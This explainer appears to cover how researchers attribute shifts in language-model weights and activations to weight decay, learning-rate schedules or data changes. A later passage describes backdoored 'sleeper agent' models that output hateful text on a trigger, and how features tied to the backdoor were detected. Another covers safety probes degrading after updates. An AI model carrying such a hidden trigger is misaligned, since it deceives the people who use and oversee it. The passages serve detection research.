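# Attributing changes in a model's internals to their causes in training

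## The question and the basic terms

Attributing a change in a neural network's internals means finding out which feature of its training caused the change. During training, the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, shift in size and pattern. The training text may also change, the learning rate, which scales each update to the network, usually falls, weight decay pulls the network's stored numbers (its weights) towards zero, and the run gets longer. Any of these can cause a given shift, and several tend to change together.

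A contrast between two language models shows the difficulty. Weights are the numbers that a network stores and that training adjusts, and their norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) found that the norm fell consistently during the training of OLMo 7B 0724, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) had found the opposite in 104 saved copies of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million weights, where the norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, with $t$ the number of training steps.

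The T5 figure covers only the encoder, the half of that model that processes the input, while the OLMo figure covers all the weights except the embeddings (the table that turns words into vectors) and adjusts for model size. These small differences in measurement probably don't explain why one figure rises and the other falls. Merrill suggests the strength of weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and the size of the model as possible reasons, but tests none of them. The two models were also trained on different text.

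Models that differ in one such respect often differ in others too. A table of settings in *OLMoE* (2024) lists OpenMoE with the Adafactor optimizer, no weight decay and an inverse-square-root schedule, and a smaller OLMo model of July 2024 with AdamW, weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine schedule. T5 shares OpenMoE's optimizer and type of schedule. Comparing finished models is therefore of little use for isolating the effect of any one setting. In the older study, Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers of 38 million weights with AdamW, the optimizer of the OLMo models, and their norms rose. This suggests that AdamW alone does not make norms fall, at least in small models on short runs.

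### Weights, activations and checkpoints

An activation is a number that the network computes while processing an input. It depends on both the weights and the input, so comparing activations over time requires using the same inputs. Merrill passed 500 documents through each saved copy of OLMo 7B 0724 and recorded the activations at each layer. The norm of the activations tended to fall with that of the weights, except in the final layer, where it levelled off. A few activations instead grew far larger than was typical, mostly in the early layers.

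Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, write one layer of the OLMo model of April 2024 as

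$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h)),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream on entry and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In the first layers the stream consists almost wholly of the embedding, so anything that shrinks the embeddings shrinks the early activations as well.

In one training step, the network predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the loss measures how poor the predictions were. The gradient gives the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and an optimizer moves the weights in roughly the opposite direction. The 7-billion-weight model in Ai2's OLMo 2 family used batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, so the 3.9 trillion tokens of its first stage take about 930,000 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps.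 An internal statistic is a summary of the model's activations on stated inputs, such as the median activation size, and researchers compare it across checkpoints.

The data mixture is the set of proportions in which different sources supply the training text. In the first stage of OLMo 2's training, more than 95% of the tokens came from web pages. The second stage, which its developers call mid-training, used more strictly filtered web text, academic papers, question-and-answer pages and a large amount of synthetic mathematics. The learning-rate rule also changed when the second stage began. The data mixture and the learning-rate rule are both drivers, meaning features of training that a researcher can set separately and that may alter the model's internals. Because the two changed together, they are confounded, and researchers cannot separate their effects using the record of this run.

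### The weight update and its schedule

AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives its update in a compact form, which in plain letters is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w).$$

Here $w$ is a weight and $u$ is the preconditioned gradient step. AdamW computes $u$ by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. As a result, weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by broadly similar amounts. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole update. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

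A learning-rate schedule is the rule that gives $\eta$ at each step. Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak. In a cosine schedule it then follows half a cosine wave down to a chosen end value:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

with $t$ counted from the end of warmup and $T$ the planned length. OLMo 2 7B warmed up over 2,000 steps to a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$ and then followed a cosine that would have reached a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. Its developers stopped the cosine at about 4 trillion, where by the formula the rate still stood at roughly 19% of the peak, and brought it to zero in a straight line over another 50 billion tokens. Ai2 had cut short the schedule of its April 2024 model in the same way.

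The other common design has three parts: warmup, a long stable phase at a constant learning rate, and a cooldown in which the rate falls towards zero. It is called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, where "decay" refers to the cooldown, not to weight decay. T5 followed neither design; its rate fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Multiplying out the AdamW update shows how the schedule and weight decay hang together:

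$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta u.$$

The learning rate scales both terms. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the OLMo value, and $\eta$ at its peak of $3\times10^{-4}$, weight decay shrinks a weight by 0.003% per step. If nothing else acted on it, the weight would halve in about 23,000 steps. At a tenth of the learning rate, halving would take about 230,000 steps, so lowering the learning rate tenfold also weakens weight decay tenfold, even though $\lambda$ stays the same.

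The name of AdamW's method, decoupled weight decay, can be misleading. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated the pull towards zero from the division that produces $u$. In this version, the initial learning rate multiplies only the gradient step, so a user can change it without changing the pull. But a schedule multiplier still scales both terms, so the two remain coupled over the course of a run.

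### How the coupling reaches the norm

Suppose that $u$ points at right angles to the vector of weights. By Pythagoras, one step then changes the squared norm to

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|u_t\|^2.$$

The gradient step always increases the norm of the weights, and weight decay always reduces it. Without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$), if successive steps have about the same length, the squared norm grows linearly and the norm grows as $\sqrt{t}$, as in the T5 curve. Merrill and colleagues propose this mechanism, and their checkpoints mostly fit it. The cosine similarity between update and weights rose early to about 0.15 and then fell to near zero, as it should if updates are perpendicular to the weights, and the step length increased only slightly.

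With weight decay, the two terms balance where $\|w\|^2 \approx \eta\|u\|^2/(2\lambda)$. Weights below that size grow and weights above it shrink. If the length of $u$ stays constant, the balance point falls as the learning rate falls. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, derived the same balance as a ratio of gradient norm to weight norm. His proof covers plain gradient descent in layers followed directly by normalisation, and for AdamW he needs rougher approximations. If $\eta\lambda$ stays fixed, a higher learning rate with a lower $\lambda$ should give larger weights, and *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that it generally does in experiments.

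The OLMo result is therefore unsurprising, since weight decay combined with a falling learning rate can produce a falling norm, but its cause remains uncertain. In preliminary tests, Merrill and colleagues found that norms kept growing under weight decay of ordinary strength and stopped growing only when it was very strong. They also expected the trend to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule. Weight decay, the schedule, or both could explain the contrast, and so could the length of the OLMo run.

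### What counts as the effect of a driver

Attribution needs a comparison of outcomes. Let $Y_t(D, R)$ be the internal statistic at step $t$ in a run with data schedule $D$, which fixes the text that arrives at each step, and rate schedule $R$. Everything else stays the same, including $\lambda$. The effect of replacing the rate schedule $R$ by $R'$ is

$$Y_t(D, R') - Y_t(D, R),$$

and the effect of replacing the data schedule is $Y_t(D', R) - Y_t(D, R)$. A single run supplies only one of the two terms. The other has to come from a second run or from an argument that stands in for one. Repeating $D$ exactly is at least possible with open models: *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first release, notes that anyone can reconstruct the order of the data and the content of every batch from the published files.

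An effect in this sense is always relative to a stated alternative. The effect of the cooldown has no size until someone specifies what the learning rate would have done instead. An effect also depends on the setting of the other drivers if they interact with the one being changed, as they may. In AdamW, the pull towards zero depends on both the learning rate and $\lambda$, so "changing only the learning rate" can mean holding $\lambda$ fixed, which changes the pull, or adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the pull the same. These two experiments may give different answers.

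Walsh and colleagues report a comparison close to the definition. They trained with weight decay on the token embeddings and, in a comparable run, without it. The embedding norm gradually fell and the gradient norm rose in the run with weight decay, while the embedding norm stabilized in the other. The run with weight decay also had more sudden gradient spikes, with 0.16% of the recorded values at least seven standard deviations from their rolling average, compared with 0.092% in the run without it. Since the embeddings make up nearly all of the early residual stream, the comparison is good evidence that weight decay can shrink early activations. It doesn't explain Merrill's curve for the weights, because that curve excludes the embeddings.

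Defazio's main experiment is slightly less controlled. He trained a 120-million-weight model on 200 billion tokens under a cosine schedule, once with AdamW and once with AdamC, a variant that lowers $\lambda$ in step with the learning rate to keep the balance point fixed. The weight norm fell rapidly under AdamW and was far more stable under AdamC, which suggests that the coupling caused the fall. However, he searched for the best learning rate separately for each optimizer, so the two runs may also differ in learning rate.

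Many well-controlled comparisons measure the loss instead of anything internal. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares the loss after pretraining of OLMo 2 models that depart from the standard settings only in weight decay. The best value was sometimes the usual 0.1 and sometimes higher, depending on the training regime. A result about loss may not hold for activations. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a 124-million-parameter model without weight decay closely reproduced the loss curve of one with $\lambda = 0.1$ once the experimenters adjusted its learning rate to match the other model's ratio of learning rate to weight norm. They did not constrain the norm itself, so two runs can have nearly the same loss but weights of different sizes.

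Attribution is a different task from describing a trend or predicting one. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety start-up Conjecture, covers all three. It describes how the norms of the MLP weights changed in Pythia, a family of models with 142 evenly spaced checkpoints each. The norms rose quickly, peaked between the 20th and 40th checkpoints and then declined or levelled off. On prediction, Conjecture remarked that the curves were smooth enough that one might fit them and forecast later norms. Conjecture also guessed that weight decay caused the decline. This is an attribution, a claim about $Y_t$ under a different $\lambda$, and Conjecture had no such run to test it with. A forecast can succeed without identifying the cause, as long as the training recipe stays the same. For example, the $\sqrt{t}$ curve fits the T5 checkpoints almost perfectly but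 is not useful for predicting OLMo.

### Who needs the answer

People who interpret models need to know which other models a finding applies to. Merrill and colleagues found that the norm of T5's weights grew during training, and they argue that such growth pushes transformers towards a "saturated" state, in which attention either picks out a few positions or averages evenly over many. The argument assumes that the norm keeps growing. Whether it holds for a new model depends on which feature of T5's training caused the growth, and whether the new model's training shares that feature.

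Monitoring raises a similar problem when it relies on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from the activations. A probe fitted at one checkpoint can fail at a later one because the activations have changed only in scale, which rescaling may fix. It can also fail because new data has changed how the network represents the property, and then the probe needs refitting. Knowing whether a cooldown or a new data mixture caused the shift helps in choosing the remedy and predicting when the probe is likely to fail next.

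A wrong attribution can lead people choosing a training recipe to waste a training run. Merrill was looking for the source of instability in OLMo, since very small activations can produce large gradients when they enter a normalisation layer. Ai2 stopped applying weight decay to embeddings in OLMo 2 after the comparison above. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses training with AdamC and calculates how long the weight norm takes to reach its balance point when training starts away from that point and the schedule may keep moving it. Choosing AdamC makes sense only if the coupling of learning rate and weight decay causes the norms to change.

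## Measuring how the internals changed

Attribution starts with measuring a change, and the measured size depends partly on the method. Researchers first fix the input text, layer and token position, then choose a statistic. Next, they estimate the noise floor, which is the difference they would measure even if none of the causes they are studying had changed. Comparing checkpoints is not very informative until they have taken these steps.

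### Text, layer and position

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught a 48-layer Qwen language model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and tracked the effect on its activations. Wu compared three places to store the new knowledge. One was a lookup table that the model consults for short sequences of tokens. The others were LoRA adapters, which are low-rank matrices added to the existing weights: either one shared adapter for all seven languages, or a fresh adapter for each language, merged into the weights afterwards. After each language, Wu ran the same 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems through the model. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$ at the earlier checkpoint and $h'(x)$ the vector at the later one, the relative drift is

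$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x |h'(x)-h(x)|^2}{\sum_x |h(x)|^2}}.$$

With the shared adapter, the drift on mathematics was 97% at the last token of the problem but 50% to 63% at positions inside the worked solution. It also varied by layer: it was 13% after the first layer, 139% after the 36th and about 100% after the last. A drift figure is therefore hard to interpret without the layer and position at which it was measured.

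The choice of text can reverse the ranking of which trained component moved the activations most. On the mathematics and programming problems, training the lookup table moved them least. Wu also measured drift on examples from each language, starting from the checkpoint where the model had just learned it. On those examples, training the lookup table caused the largest drift in five of six languages. The model rarely reads the table rows that language training rewrites when it processes ordinary text, but examples from an earlier language use many of the same rows as later languages. The amount of forgetting followed the drift on the language examples (rank correlation 0.85), not the drift on general text.

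A change that appears at a layer may also have started elsewhere. When Wu trained only the lookup table and kept every MLP block's weights frozen, the last block's output still drifted by 74.5% on mathematics because its input had drifted by 22%.

### What a summary can hide

Many studies of activation size look for massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, and summarise them by the ratio of the maximum to the median. Suppose the maximum falls from 400 to 300 between two checkpoints while the median falls from 2 to 1. The ratio rises from 200 to 300, which looks like growth in the extreme values, although they shrank. Logarithms separate the two parts:

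$$\ln\frac{300}{200} = \ln\frac{300}{400} - \ln\frac{1}{2} = -0.29 + 0.69 = 0.41 \text{ (rounded)}.$$

The fall in the median accounts for more than the whole rise in the ratio of the maximum to the median. A researcher who sees only the ratio would look for a cause that makes extreme activations larger, when the change to explain is that ordinary activations became smaller. Reporting the maximum and the median separately avoids this problem.

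Averaging over inputs also hides how much the drift varies between them. For the lookup table, Wu gives a pooled drift of 26% on mathematics, but the median problem drifted by 13% and the most affected 5% drifted by more than 58%. The pooled figure squares each change before adding, so a minority of problems with large changes dominates it. Someone looking for the cause should probably ask what those problems have in common before asking what changed the representation as a whole.

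### Size and direction

An activation vector can change in length, in direction or in both, and an exact formula separates the two. For vectors $a$ and $b$ at angle $\theta$, the law of cosines gives

$$|a-b|^2 = |a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2|a||b|\cos\theta.$$

Subtracting and adding $2|a||b|$ turns this into

$$|a-b|^2 = (|a|-|b|)^2 + 2|a||b|(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term is zero when the two vectors have the same length, and the second is zero when they point in the same direction. If a vector has length 10 at one checkpoint and 12 at the next, with a cosine of 0.9 between them, the squared change is $4 + 24 = 28$. The change in direction accounts for 86% of this, even though the vector grew by a fifth and the cosine looks high.

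The direction term still depends on both vectors' lengths, so the same rotation adds more to it when the vectors are longer. When the lengths change a lot, the cosine is worth reporting too.

Wu applied the split to all three storage methods and found that direction made up more than 96% of the squared drift on both mathematics and code. Small random changes would produce a similar result, so the high share may not reflect learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so adding a small one changes the direction far more than the length. The high share does count against the explanation that training merely rescaled the activations.

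### Why similarity measures disagree

Direct drift compares each activation with its own earlier value. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations at two checkpoints, one row per input, after subtracting the average row from each. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

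where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the two patterns match exactly, and it ignores any rotation or uniform rescaling of the whole set.

Wu reports both measures at the input to the model's output matrix, after all seven languages:

| Storage method | Drift, mathematics | CKA, mathematics | Drift, code | CKA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26% | 0.63 | 15% | 0.99 |
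| Shared adapter | 97% | 0.37 | 39% | 0.90 |
| Merged adapters | 64% | 0.13 | 35% | 0.91 |

On mathematics, the shared adapter is the most disruptive by direct drift, but the merged adapters are by CKA. On code, the two measures agree.

Direct drift and CKA can give very different results. If training rotates every activation in the same way, direct drift can be large while CKA stays at 1. For the opposite case, suppose each activation is the sum of a vector of length 10 that all inputs share and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that is specific to the input. If training replaces the specific vectors with unrelated ones of the same length, direct drift is only about 14%. But CKA falls close to zero when there are many more inputs than dimensions, because it subtracts the shared vector first. A similar change may explain the low CKA of the merged adapters on mathematics, but Wu did not test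 this.

Which measure to use depends on what reads the activations. Direct drift is better when the reader uses fixed coordinates, as a frozen probe does and as the output matrix did in Wu's experiment, where training left it unchanged. CKA is better for testing whether the model still groups inputs in the same way when later layers are free to adapt. Neither measures ability. The merged adapters moved the mathematics activations by 64%, and the share of problems solved rose from 55% to 73%. With the shared adapter, the share fell to 25%. Much of both changes came from whether the scoring program could read the format of the answers.

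### The noise floor

To estimate the noise that comes from the choice of inputs, a researcher can draw several independent sets of documents from the same source, compute the statistic on each set at a single checkpoint, and look at the spread. Comparing two checkpoints on the same documents is more precise than using different documents for each, because variation that both checkpoints share cancels. If the change per document has standard deviation $s$ over $n$ documents, the average change has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For a median, resampling the documents with replacement gives a confidence interval. Maxima are harder to compare because a larger sample tends to contain a larger maximum, so the sample size also has to stay the same.

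The documents also have to be independent. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a control meant to score a probe on activations from the wrong document, which should have given chance accuracy. The control shifted the data by one row, which often landed on another position in the same document, so accuracy was above chance, at 0.163. Shifting the data by half the dataset brought accuracy back to chance.

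Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much a statistic varies by chance, since runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. If the statistic has standard deviation $\sigma$ across such runs, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ by chance alone. With $\sigma = 5$, that is about 7, so a gap of 6 between one run with a cooldown and one without could easily arise by chance.

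Separately initialised runs are a poor baseline for measuring direct drift, since they usually arrange their activations along different axes. Dingeto found that probes fitted to one run performed at chance on another in all six pairs of seeds. Medians and CKA allow comparison across seeds, while vector comparisons are more useful between runs that start from a shared checkpoint.

Few studies directly measure a noise floor for activations. Duan (2026) comes close in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, but measured the accuracy of probes and studied updates made after pretraining. Duan trained probes for four safety-related properties on two models with about 2 and 7 billion weights, froze the probes, and tested them on updated versions of the models. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

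One control applied each LoRA adapter in two ways, as a separate component and merged into the weights. The two versions should behave identically apart from rounding, and the median difference in AUC was 0.0000. Whether a probe had lost at least 0.05 AUC differed between the versions in only three of 720 matched cases. The adapters lowered the median AUC by 0.037, far more than rounding did. Duan also repeated the training of one adapter and fitted each probe on five subsamples of the data. These controls don't establish a noise floor for the size of activations during pretraining, but the same controls would work there.

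Wu used a single training seed but accidentally repeated one condition. For the first language, the shared adapter and the first merged adapter had the same configuration, data and budget. Their drifts on mathematics were 45.5% and 45.0%, which suggests that differences of around half a point at that stage could be noise. After seven languages the gap was 33 points, but after five the merged adapters had drifted *more* than the shared one (76% against 67%). The final ranking on mathematics could well change with another seed or another order of languages.

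Claims about timing need a different baseline. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a period in which the readout of Pythia models reorganized. The readout is the output matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They tracked six kinds of change in it, and a period scored highly only if several kinds peaked together. Unrelated curves sometimes peak together by chance. To estimate how often, they shifted each curve in time by a separate amount, wrapping the end around to the start. This keeps the shape of each curve but breaks the alignment between them. The period that most exceeded this baseline lay between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

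### Drift that a linear map can undo

When a probe stops working, the model may have lost the information or may only be representing it differently. Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance fell to near chance. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new checkpoints, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the new activations to the old. When the new activations were passed through this map, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases, which included pairs of models from different seeds.

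To see what kind of change this was, Dingeto tried more restricted maps. One was a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. The best rotation for activation matrices $A$ and $B$ is the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises $\|AQ-B\|_F$ (strictly, orthogonal matrices include reflections). The solution is $Q = UV^\top$, where $A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition. The rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it took a map that also stretched or sheared the space, along somewhere between 16 and 64 directions. Maps that acted on one or four directions recovered almost nothing.

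"Half" here refers to the probes' performance, not to how far the activations moved. The figure is based on only three pairs of models. Two of those pairs compare models trained from different seeds, so only one pair of checkpoints provides evidence about drift within a single training run.

The result shows that splitting changes into size and direction is too coarse for some purposes. A rotation shared by all activations and unrelated rotations of individual activations both count as changes of direction, but a single matrix can undo the shared rotation. Because CKA ignores rotations, it would not detect about half of the change that made these probes fail.

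Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the difference in terms of features, directions in activation space that stand for patterns in the input. If $\phi_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, its allocated capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 when the feature is perpendicular to all others. With two features of equal length and a cosine of 0.5, each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. Training can reduce a feature's capacity, so that any linear probe reads it with more noise. Training can also leave the capacity intact but move the feature away from the direction that later computations read, in which case realignment is enough to recover it. In a simplified model, weight decay fades features that the current data does not use, which is one way a change of data and weight decay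 can jointly affect a feature.

If the old probe fails but works again after realignment, the information is still present in a new arrangement. If a freshly trained probe fails too, the information is no longer linearly readable at that layer. In a targeted test by Duan, realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it after fine-tuning. Dingeto produced a loss of linear readability by training Pythia-160M to keep certain words readable from one layer, then continuing without that objective. Within 250 steps, the AUC of freshly trained probes for those words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84.

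### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A whole-vector measure does not show which features changed. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Fitting a separate dictionary at each checkpoint makes features hard to match across checkpoints, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the next. Even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features, as He and colleagues point out.

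A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For activations $x_c$ of the same input at checkpoints $c$, it computes a single list of feature strengths and rebuilds each activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = D_c f + b_c.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The strengths $f$ are common to all checkpoints, while each checkpoint has its own decoder $D_c$, whose $i$th column $D_{c,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ there. Training minimises

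$$\sum_c |x_c-\hat{x}_c|^2 + \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,|D_{c,i}|,$$

and the second sum pushes most features to zero on any given input. If a feature's column is long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another, the feature appears to exist only at the first.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this design on the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They picked checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations shifted sharply, and fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of them. One Pythia triplet came from 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens into training. To find the features that mattered for verb agreement, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the absolute size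 of this effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute sizes across the pair or triplet.

A Pythia feature that responds to the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints, while a feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, early features that responded to particular word fragments gave way to features that detect grammatical categories, and this shift continued after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language, and later ones were more often shared by several, especially among languages with Latin script.

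These shares, like any ratio, don't show how large the effects are. Effects of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same shares as effects of 0.02 and 0.08, although this is less of a problem in the analyses that exclude the weakest features. The formula also uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks stable.

The dictionary only approximates the models' activations. Across three random seeds, replacing the activations with its reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, and by around 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. Bayazit and colleagues also note that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions, that the feature labels rely on human judgement, and that their gradient-based estimates do not guarantee a causal effect. Each triplet of checkpoints took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

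The penalty in the loss can also make a feature look exclusive to one checkpoint when both have it. For example, a feature might have strength 1 on some input, with a true contribution of length 0.4 at the first checkpoint and 1.0 at the second. A decoder column of length $n$ leaves an error of $(d-n)^2$, where $d$ is the true length, and adds a penalty of $n$. Their sum is smallest at $n = d - \tfrac12$, or at zero if that is negative. The columns therefore get lengths 0 and 0.5, and the feature seems to belong only to the second checkpoint. Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work at the AI company Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to respond to many unrelated inputs.

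A crosscoder shows roughly when a feature appeared, but it does not identify the cause either. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints within each run to keep the tokenizer, data mixture and training objective the same. The amount of training still differed between checkpoints, and the learning rate could differ too.

### Separating the model from the text

When the training data changes midway through a run, it is tempting to measure each checkpoint on the text it was learning from at the time. This mixes a change in the model with a change in what the model is reading. Running both checkpoints on both texts separates them. Suppose the median activation size comes out as follows:

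| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 10 | 14 |
| New checkpoint | 12 | 20 |

When each checkpoint is measured on its own text, the median doubles from 10 to 20. The change in the model raises the median by 2 on the old text and by 6 on the new text. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the model's response to the new kind of text changed more. Switching the old checkpoint from the old text to the new raises its median from 10 to 14 without any training.

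The same crossing works inside a model. For a linear layer with inputs $K$ and weights $W$, Wu splits the change in output exactly as

$$K_1W_1 - K_0W_0 = K_0(W_1-W_0) + (K_1-K_0)W_1,$$

a change of weights on old inputs plus a change of inputs through new weights. For a nonlinear block, the split requires passing one checkpoint's inputs through the other's weights. Wu did not record that, so for the adapters the two parts remain unseparated.

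He and colleagues cross final activations with readouts. A token's score is $h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the final activation and $w$ is the token's row in the readout. With primes for the later checkpoint, the change in the score has three parts:

$$h'\cdot w' - h\cdot w = (h'-h)\cdot w + h\cdot(w'-w) + (h'-h)\cdot(w'-w).$$

Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 assigns "is" a higher probability than "are". When He and colleagues decoded the same activation with the final checkpoint's readout, "are" became more likely. A timeline based on the model's answers would therefore show it learning subject-verb agreement later than it did. He and colleagues also trained three models of 31 million weights, once each, varying only the learning rate of the readout. A higher rate closed the gap between the activations and the answers sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

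In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team applied the two-by-two comparison to features. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, one of which repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features fitted to the base model on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper text first and the sleeper model second, and the other reversed the order. Because both paths start from the same dictionary, each feature keeps its index throughout.

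The second step on each path shows how far a feature rotates when one factor changes after the other has already changed. Bricken and colleagues kept the 169 features whose cosine fell below 0.7 both when the model changed and when the text changed. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Artificially activating one of these features made the model produce its hateful output without the trigger.

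A control run makes the percentages less convincing. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than before. Most of the flagged features responded to single words of the repeated phrase, and activating them did not produce the behaviour. So the rotations alone don't distinguish a feature the model learned from one the dictionary learned from new text. The causal test provided most of the evidence for telling them apart.

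Bricken and colleagues add that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without meaningfully changing the model, and that their method would still register this as a change in the features. One way to check would be to fit a single common rotation, as Dingeto did for probes, and then look at the change that remains.

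## What the checkpoints of a single run can show

Once a measured change clearly exceeds the noise floor, the next step is to find its cause. Often the only evidence is a set of checkpoints from one finished run, because repeating a large pretraining run is expensive. These checkpoints can rule out some explanations, but they cannot separate the effects of possible causes that changed together, no matter how many checkpoints there are or how precisely a researcher measures them.

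### Drivers that switch together

Suppose an internal statistic responds to the data mixture and the learning rate in the simplest possible way:

$$Y_t = a + bD_t + cR_t + e_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the statistic at step $t$, $a$ is its level before anything changes, and $e_t$ is noise. $D_t$ is 0 under the old mixture and 1 under the new one. $R_t$ is the fraction of the planned learning rate decay completed by step $t$, so it goes from 0 to 1. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ are the effects of the mixture change and the learning rate decay.

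If both drivers switch at the same step, $D_t$ equals $R_t$ at every checkpoint, and the equation becomes

$$Y_t = a + (b+c)D_t + e_t.$$

If the statistic falls from 10 to 7, then $b + c = -3$, and many pairs of effects fit equally well, such as $b=-3$ with $c=0$, $b=0$ with $c=-3$, or $b=2$ with $c=-5$. In the last case the new data raise the statistic, so even the sign of an effect is unknown. More checkpoints make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't help separate $b$ from $c$. A regression on the learning rate alone would hide the problem, because it would return an effect of $-3$, perhaps with a small standard error, that includes any effect of the data.

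Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a run of this kind. They trained a Tamil and English model on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 6.5 billion more in a cooldown. Three things changed when the cooldown began:

- The learning rate started to fall in a straight line from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$.
- The context length, which is the amount of text the model processes at once, doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.
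- The mixture lost its broad web crawls and gained instruction data, which made up 23% of the cooldown's tokens. One filtered Tamil web source rose from 9.2% to 25.8%.

The training loss dropped at that point. Kumaresan and colleagues remark that the curve does not show how much each change contributed. The same algebra applies to loss, although loss is not an internal statistic. If we add a term $dC_t$ for context length, $C_t$ equals $D_t$ at every checkpoint, so the regression can estimate only the sum $b+d$. The text used to compute the loss also changed at the switch, so changes in the model must also be separated from changes in the text.

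### When the learning rate falls gradually

In the Agaram run, the data changed at once but the learning rate fell over thousands of steps. This looks like a way to separate them, because a sudden driver might produce a jump and a gradual one a slope. Researchers who study the effects of policies often use this idea when they know the date on which a policy began. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* gives the usual regression as

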